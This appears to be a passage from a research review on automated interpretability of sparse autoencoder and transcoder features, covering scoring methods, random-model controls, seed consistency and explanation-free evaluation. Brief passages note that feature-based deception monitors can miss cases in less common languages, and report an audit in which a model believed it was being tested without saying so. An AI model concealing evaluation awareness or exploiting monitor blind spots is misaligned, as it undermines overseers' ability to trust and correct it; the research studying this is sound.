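These figures come from a fairly easy test, because the inactive passages were random. A random passage seldom resembles the active ones, so even a vague explanation can rule it out. In the 2024 post, EleutherAI had tried a harder version of detection that took its inactive passages from the ten features most similar to the one being tested. Accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. Some of those passages may have activated the original feature, since similar features often occur together, but the explanations were also too imprecise to tell similar features apart.

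EleutherAI renamed the library Delphi, after the Greek temple with the inscription "Know thyself". It can use models on a researcher's computer or over the internet, and it also works with transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce a model component's output from its input. The team released its explanations for the Gemma and Llama SAEs with Neuronpedia, an online directory of features, so that others could search them or look for errors.

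### Narrow explanations and output features

Researchers often show the explainer only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. These tend to be the clearest examples, but they can be unusually alike. One Gemma feature was active on words related to "buffer". The explainer described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects when it was given only the strongest examples. When it was given a random sample of all active examples, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the TV character name "Buffy". The broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

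Broad sampling can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the random sample produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54 on the two tests. The explanation based on the strongest examples scored 0.89 on both. Across more than 500 features, though, sampling from ten levels of activation gave a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the strongest examples alone. Researchers would miss this modest advantage if they also scored explanations only on the strongest examples, as earlier work often did.

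Some features are hard to explain with either kind of sampling because the text that activates them has no obvious pattern. In a Pythia model, Juang found a feature that was active on assorted punctuation and function words but made "her" and "she" more likely as the next word. Paulo and colleagues use the term "output features" for features like this, which change the model's output in a way that is easy to describe. One in Gemma makes words related to reputation more likely, although its ordinary explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

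Intervention scoring, the fifth method, is for these features. The researchers increase a feature's activation while the model writes up to eight tokens, and then measure how much the new text raises the probability of the explanation:

S = E[log p(z | text with the intervention)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)].

Here p is the probability the scorer gives to explanation z after reading the text, and E is the average over prompts. A very strong intervention can make a model produce the same words every time, which is easy to describe but not very informative. The team therefore compared interventions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

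Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that look unexplainable from their inputs have a describable effect. However, the relationship was weak, and interventions in early layers had low scores throughout. Unlike the other four methods, intervention scoring tests what a feature causes, which matters to anyone who wants to use the feature for steering.

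### Good scores from random models

An explanation can predict a feature well even if the feature reflects nothing that the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which are useless at predicting text. They used EleutherAI's method to explain 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more clearly for the smaller ones.

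They also replaced the list of numbers the trained model normally receives for each token with random numbers, drawn anew each time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. This helps explain the result, because in an ordinary random model the same token always starts as the same list of numbers, and random layers don't erase that regularity. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word, and "activates on this word" is an accurate explanation. The structure comes from the text, though the toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may also make it sparser.

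To look for a difference that fuzzing had missed, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active on one token has H = 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models H rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. H is only a rough guide to abstractness, because a feature active on many unrelated tokens would also have a high value.

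Paulo and colleagues had included two controls, but neither settles this question. When they gave the scorer explanations that belonged to other features, the median scores were 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. The scorer was therefore using the content of the explanations. When they replaced the trained SAE with a random one, the medians were 0.55 and 0.54, so training the SAE clearly helped it find features that a model could describe. But both controls used a normally trained language model. They did not test an SAE trained on a random language model, the case in which Heap and colleagues found high scores.

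Heap and colleagues' result undermines the use of a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model learned. They point out that SAEs may still find something of interest in trained models. Fuzzing may also still be useful for choosing between two explanations of the same feature. In later papers, Paulo and Belrose pursued the wider problem by scoring features without explanations and by trying to run part of a model on explanations alone.

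### Do explanations hold in other languages?

An explanation may also fail on kinds of text that the explainer was never given. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert text exactly from one alphabet to the other without changing its wording or meaning. The explanations came from Neuronpedia's own system, not Delphi, and described features of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

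Karne took 300 sentences and selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose explanations described the content. If those explanations were right, the features should also have been active on the Serbian versions. In layer 53, the deepest of the four tested, they were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian versions. The rate was 25.6% for Serbian in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% in Cyrillic. For example, a feature explained as "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier only when the sentence was in Cyrillic.

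The selection favours English and Russian, so it exaggerates their advantage over Serbian, but it can't explain the difference between the two alphabets. Another feature may also have represented the same content when the expected one did not activate. Even so, someone using a feature to monitor a model for deception could miss cases in less common languages, and the explanation would not reveal this gap. Karne suggests giving explainers examples in several languages, but has not tested whether that helps.

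### Agents and other ways to describe activations

Newer systems let a language model run experiments before it settles on an explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduced InterpAgent, which writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model being studied, revises its explanation where the predictions fail, and repeats. Three of its seven quality measures adapt detection, fuzzing and surprisal. In one case, it replaced an explanation about technology and troubleshooting with one about informal French, which the original had missed.

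The French example shows that revision can help, but the overall results don't show that it usually does. A revised explanation ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking included one original and four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, a revision ranked first for only 64% of features, which is worse than that baseline.

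Agents have produced stronger results for plain neurons, which scored poorly in the 2025 paper. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model, and write descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the newer descriptions work best for strong activations. Still, the low neuron scores in the earlier paper may be partly due to its one-step explanations and its use of weak as well as strong activations.

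Another approach is to write the explanations in a structured language instead of ordinary prose. EleutherAI had suggested a simple formal grammar in its 2024 post, with explanations such as "Activates on the token pizza in the context of crust". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a similar language in *Semantic Regexes*. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary prose, but shorter and more consistent. They could also be used to compare the complexity of features across a model's layers.

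Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not use separate features. One language model turns a whole list of activations into text, another tries to rebuild the list from that text, and the two train together to reduce the error (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that monitoring activations directly is becoming more urgent because models may do more of their reasoning without putting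 it into words.

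## Testing how far sparse features can be trusted

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose released three papers about weaknesses that explanation scores don't reveal. They compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, proposed transcoders as a replacement for SAEs, and tried to run part of a model on explanations alone. In July they introduced a way to judge features without explanations.

### Same data, different features

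Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every concept a model uses, so that people could check, for example, that it would never lie. This assumes that there is one correct list. If there is, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn much the same features, even if they start from different random weights.

Paulo had the idea of testing this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on a feedforward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M. Each was a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token, and had 32,768 features. All received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

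Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE might correspond to feature 30,000 in another. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in the first SAE with a different one in the second and makes the total similarity as large as possible:

maximise Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i)).

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the rebuilt activations, and π(i) is its partner in the second SAE. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then made a second pairing from the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

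By this definition, two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no partner in any of the other eight. The overlap was lowest in the largest model, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

Many of the unpaired features made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. The partner's explanation, which vaguely described characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Shared features had better explanations on average, but someone who trained a single SAE would miss some understandable features.

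Longer training increased the overlap, while more features or a larger k reduced it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on activation size overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the many solutions that training can reach. They suggest that TopK may make this worse because a feature's output jumps when it enters or leaves the top k. In their view, an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

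### How much the disagreement matters

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) objected in *Position* that this was too pessimistic. They reached a consistency of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. The two results can both be right, because Song, Muhamed and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity of matched features, while Paulo and Belrose counted the share of features above a threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but at most half of the features would count as shared.

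Song and colleagues also showed theoretically that, under certain conditions, including exact reconstruction and enough varied data, only one set of sparse features can explain the data, apart from their order and scale. In a small artificial dataset with 16 known features, TopK SAEs recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. The ranking was reversed on GPT-2, probably because the artificial data met the conditions much better than a real model does. In a later version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they ask researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

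In the most detailed follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. They compared only the directions that features add, used the same 0.7 threshold, and allowed several features to match the same one. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

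Deleting the unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The explanations of unstable features also tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. The earlier two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Its three arrows lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives new arrows that each have a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so none match. But if activations in that plane point equally often in every direction, the new arrows describe them just as well. An artificial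 model with 20 features packed into a plane produced this kind of instability, although that doesn't prove that the same mechanism causes every unstable feature in a real model.

More stable types of SAE can be less accurate at reconstructing a model's activations. With about 62 active features per token, an SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it reproduced 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations. A TopK SAE with 64 active features reproduced 89%, with 9.8% unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Researchers might stop training too early if they track only reconstruction. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which used a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes over the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising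 for more than 1,000. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a constraint linking each feature's encoder and decoder weights, which made SAEs with different seeds more alike.

These comparisons depend on what it means for two features to be the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two features can add the same direction without ever being active together, and that two features can always be active together but add directions at right angles. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder weights to match, which gives some protection against the first case. In the second case, their method would count the features as different even though they respond to the same text.

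### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of a component, such as a feedforward network, from the list x that enters it, using only a few active features. Each feature detects something in the input and adds something to the output, so it describes a small part of what the network does.

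The drawback is that a few features at a time can't easily reproduce everything a feedforward network does. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a shortcut from input to output, which was Belrose's idea. The resulting skip transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

The first term is the sparse part, whose features people can try to explain. The term W_skip x, called the skip connection, handles the part of the network's behaviour that is a linear function of its input, leaving the features to represent the rest.

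Paulo and his co-authors trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the same feedforward networks in four models, with 32 active features per token. They ran the explanation pipeline on about 500 features from each. They measured lost accuracy by replacing the original network's output with each sparse network's output and recording the percentage increase in the model's prediction error, or loss.

| Model | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
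|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.746 | 0.864 | 0.702 | 0.809 | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.727 | 0.838 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.772 | 0.857 | 0.717 | 0.794 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.758 | 0.796 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on every measure in the table. The team also tested transcoders without the skip connection on Pythia 160M. These had much better explanation scores than SAEs but increased the loss more (1.23%, compared with 1.10% for SAEs). So skip transcoders had better explanations because they predict the output from the input, and the skip connection made them more accurate.

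That weakens the case somewhat, because nobody has explained what the skip connection does. It is a dense matrix with no labelled features, and the paper leaves its analysis to future work. The SAEs for Gemma may also have been a weak baseline. They reproduced only 17 to 22% of the variation in the network's output, while the skip transcoders reproduced 67 to 82%. In Pythia 160M, the gap was less than 6 percentage points in five of the six layers tested.

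Paulo and colleagues nevertheless recommended that researchers working on feedforward networks switch to transcoders. They also pointed out that skip transcoders can be adapted to the residual stream, the vector that each layer adds to, for researchers who prefer SAEs because SAEs work there. Adding the identity matrix to W_skip makes a skip transcoder add its input to its output, so it predicts the residual stream after the feedforward network. In February 2026, dblp still listed the paper only as a preprint.

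Other tests did not show a clear advantage. The team used SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, to measure feature absorption. This happens when a specific feature, such as "the token lion", stops a general one, such as "starts with L", from being active when it should be. Lower absorption scores are better. In one layer of Llama, the SAE scored 81 and the skip transcoder scored 5, but in another layer the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder scored 52. Chanin later found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two other SAEBench measures were unfit for evaluating SAEs and that the remaining ones were noisy too.

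Explanation scores have a similar problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that how explanations were generated and scored explained more of the variation in scores than the features did. This matters more for comparisons between papers than for Paulo and colleagues' comparison, which used one pipeline for both kinds of network. But a different pipeline might change the size of the advantage.

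### Running part of a model on explanations

If an explanation fully captured a feature, someone who had only the explanation could predict the feature's activation on any text. In the rewriting paper, Paulo and Belrose tested this with a 32,768-feature skip transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced its encoder, the part that computes how active each feature is, with Llama 3 8B. For each feature, Llama received the explanation and a passage of text and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token matched. The transcoder's decoder then turned these predictions into an output for the rest of Pythia. Doing this for 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

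Llama's raw ratings were far too high, because it saw signs of a feature almost everywhere. Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation, which replaces each prediction p with

a = F_true⁻¹(F_pred(p)).

F_pred(p) is the share of Llama's predictions for that feature at or below p, and F_true⁻¹ gives the real activation at the same rank. For example, if a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of Llama's predictions stay above zero. The correction keeps Llama's ranking of the passages but makes the feature active about as often and as strongly as it should be.

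Even then, the rewritten model did about as badly as one in which the transcoder's output was set to zero, so predicting that every feature was always off would have worked about as well as using the explanations. Its loss was similar to that of Pythia after 10 to 15% of its training. Part of the increase in loss came from the transcoder itself, which set the model back to about 25% of its training even with its real activations. Without quantile normalisation, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

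This test is very demanding because only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on each token. A predictor that correctly identified 99% of the inactive features would still wrongly mark more than 300 as active, ten times the true number. Llama correctly identified about 80%, which means some 6,500 false positives per token. Quantile normalisation removed most of these but also turned off many features that Llama had correctly marked as active. An explanation can therefore score well on detection, where half of the passages activate the feature, and still be useless for this test.

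In one variation, the researchers matched Llama's predictions to the real activations on the test passages themselves, and the rewritten model did better than zeroing. A real replacement wouldn't have that information, but they expected a larger sample of predictions to give a similar improvement, though they couldn't afford to check. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also have made better use of the same explanations. Paulo and Belrose mostly blamed the explanations, which they called "severely wanting", and proposed showing the explainer pairs of very similar features so that it would describe the differences. Their explainer also received no feedback on how well its explanations worked, whereas Anthropic's later natural language autoencoders are trained with such feedback.

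### Judging features without explanations

A bad score can mean that a feature makes no sense or that the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried to separate these two cases in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They also questioned whether a feature needs a short verbal description. By their definition, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't.

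The main test is intruder detection, which Paulo adapted from a task researchers had used for lists of words. A judge sees five short passages. Four activate the feature being tested to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

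Paulo and Belrose, the human judges, tested 105 features from SAEs on the small open model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83) but were usually slightly lower. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so the test needs a capable judge.

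A variation tested whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five passages now activated the feature, but one did so more weakly or more strongly than the rest. If features were simple on-off signals for one concept, the odd passage would be impossible to spot. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four of the strongest in 51% of trials, but found a strong passage among weak ones in only 13%, which is below chance. A feature's meaning therefore seems to change with its strength, but in a less orderly way than a scale from "slightly" to "very".

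The second method is cheaper. It works like embedding scoring, but with example passages in place of the explanation. A new passage q gets the score

Δ = (1/N) [Σᵢ cos(q, eᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ cos(q, eᵢ⁻)],

where the eᵢ⁺ are N passages that activate the feature and the eᵢ⁻ are N that don't. If the feature is coherent, new passages that activate it should score higher than others. An ordinary embedding model was poor at this, probably because it didn't understand the highlighting. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the humans' results. After fine-tuning on about 300 features from a transcoder, the correlation was 0.78, about the same as the 0.75 for a language model doing the intruder task. (The paper's conclusion still describes the embedding method as the less accurate one, which was true in the 2025 preprint.)

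But fuzzing, which uses explanations, agreed with the humans just as well, at 0.77. Detection reached only 0.48. The new methods avoid the choices about prompts and examples that van der Ben and colleagues found influential, and they save the work of writing explanations, but these results don't show that they measure interpretability more accurately than fuzzing. The human standard is also narrow because the only judges were two authors, although their scores had a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features that both judged.

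A feature that people easily recognise may still be of little use. Wang et al. (2026) found in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* that once they selected the features best suited to steering, an SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how useful it was for steering.

Intruder detection may also have the weakness that Heap and colleagues found in fuzzing, since many features in a model with random weights fire on a single word, which would make the intruder easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose did not test their methods on such a model. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds might be a better safeguard. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, explanations could still score well on detection, but very few of the features reappeared when they changed the seed.
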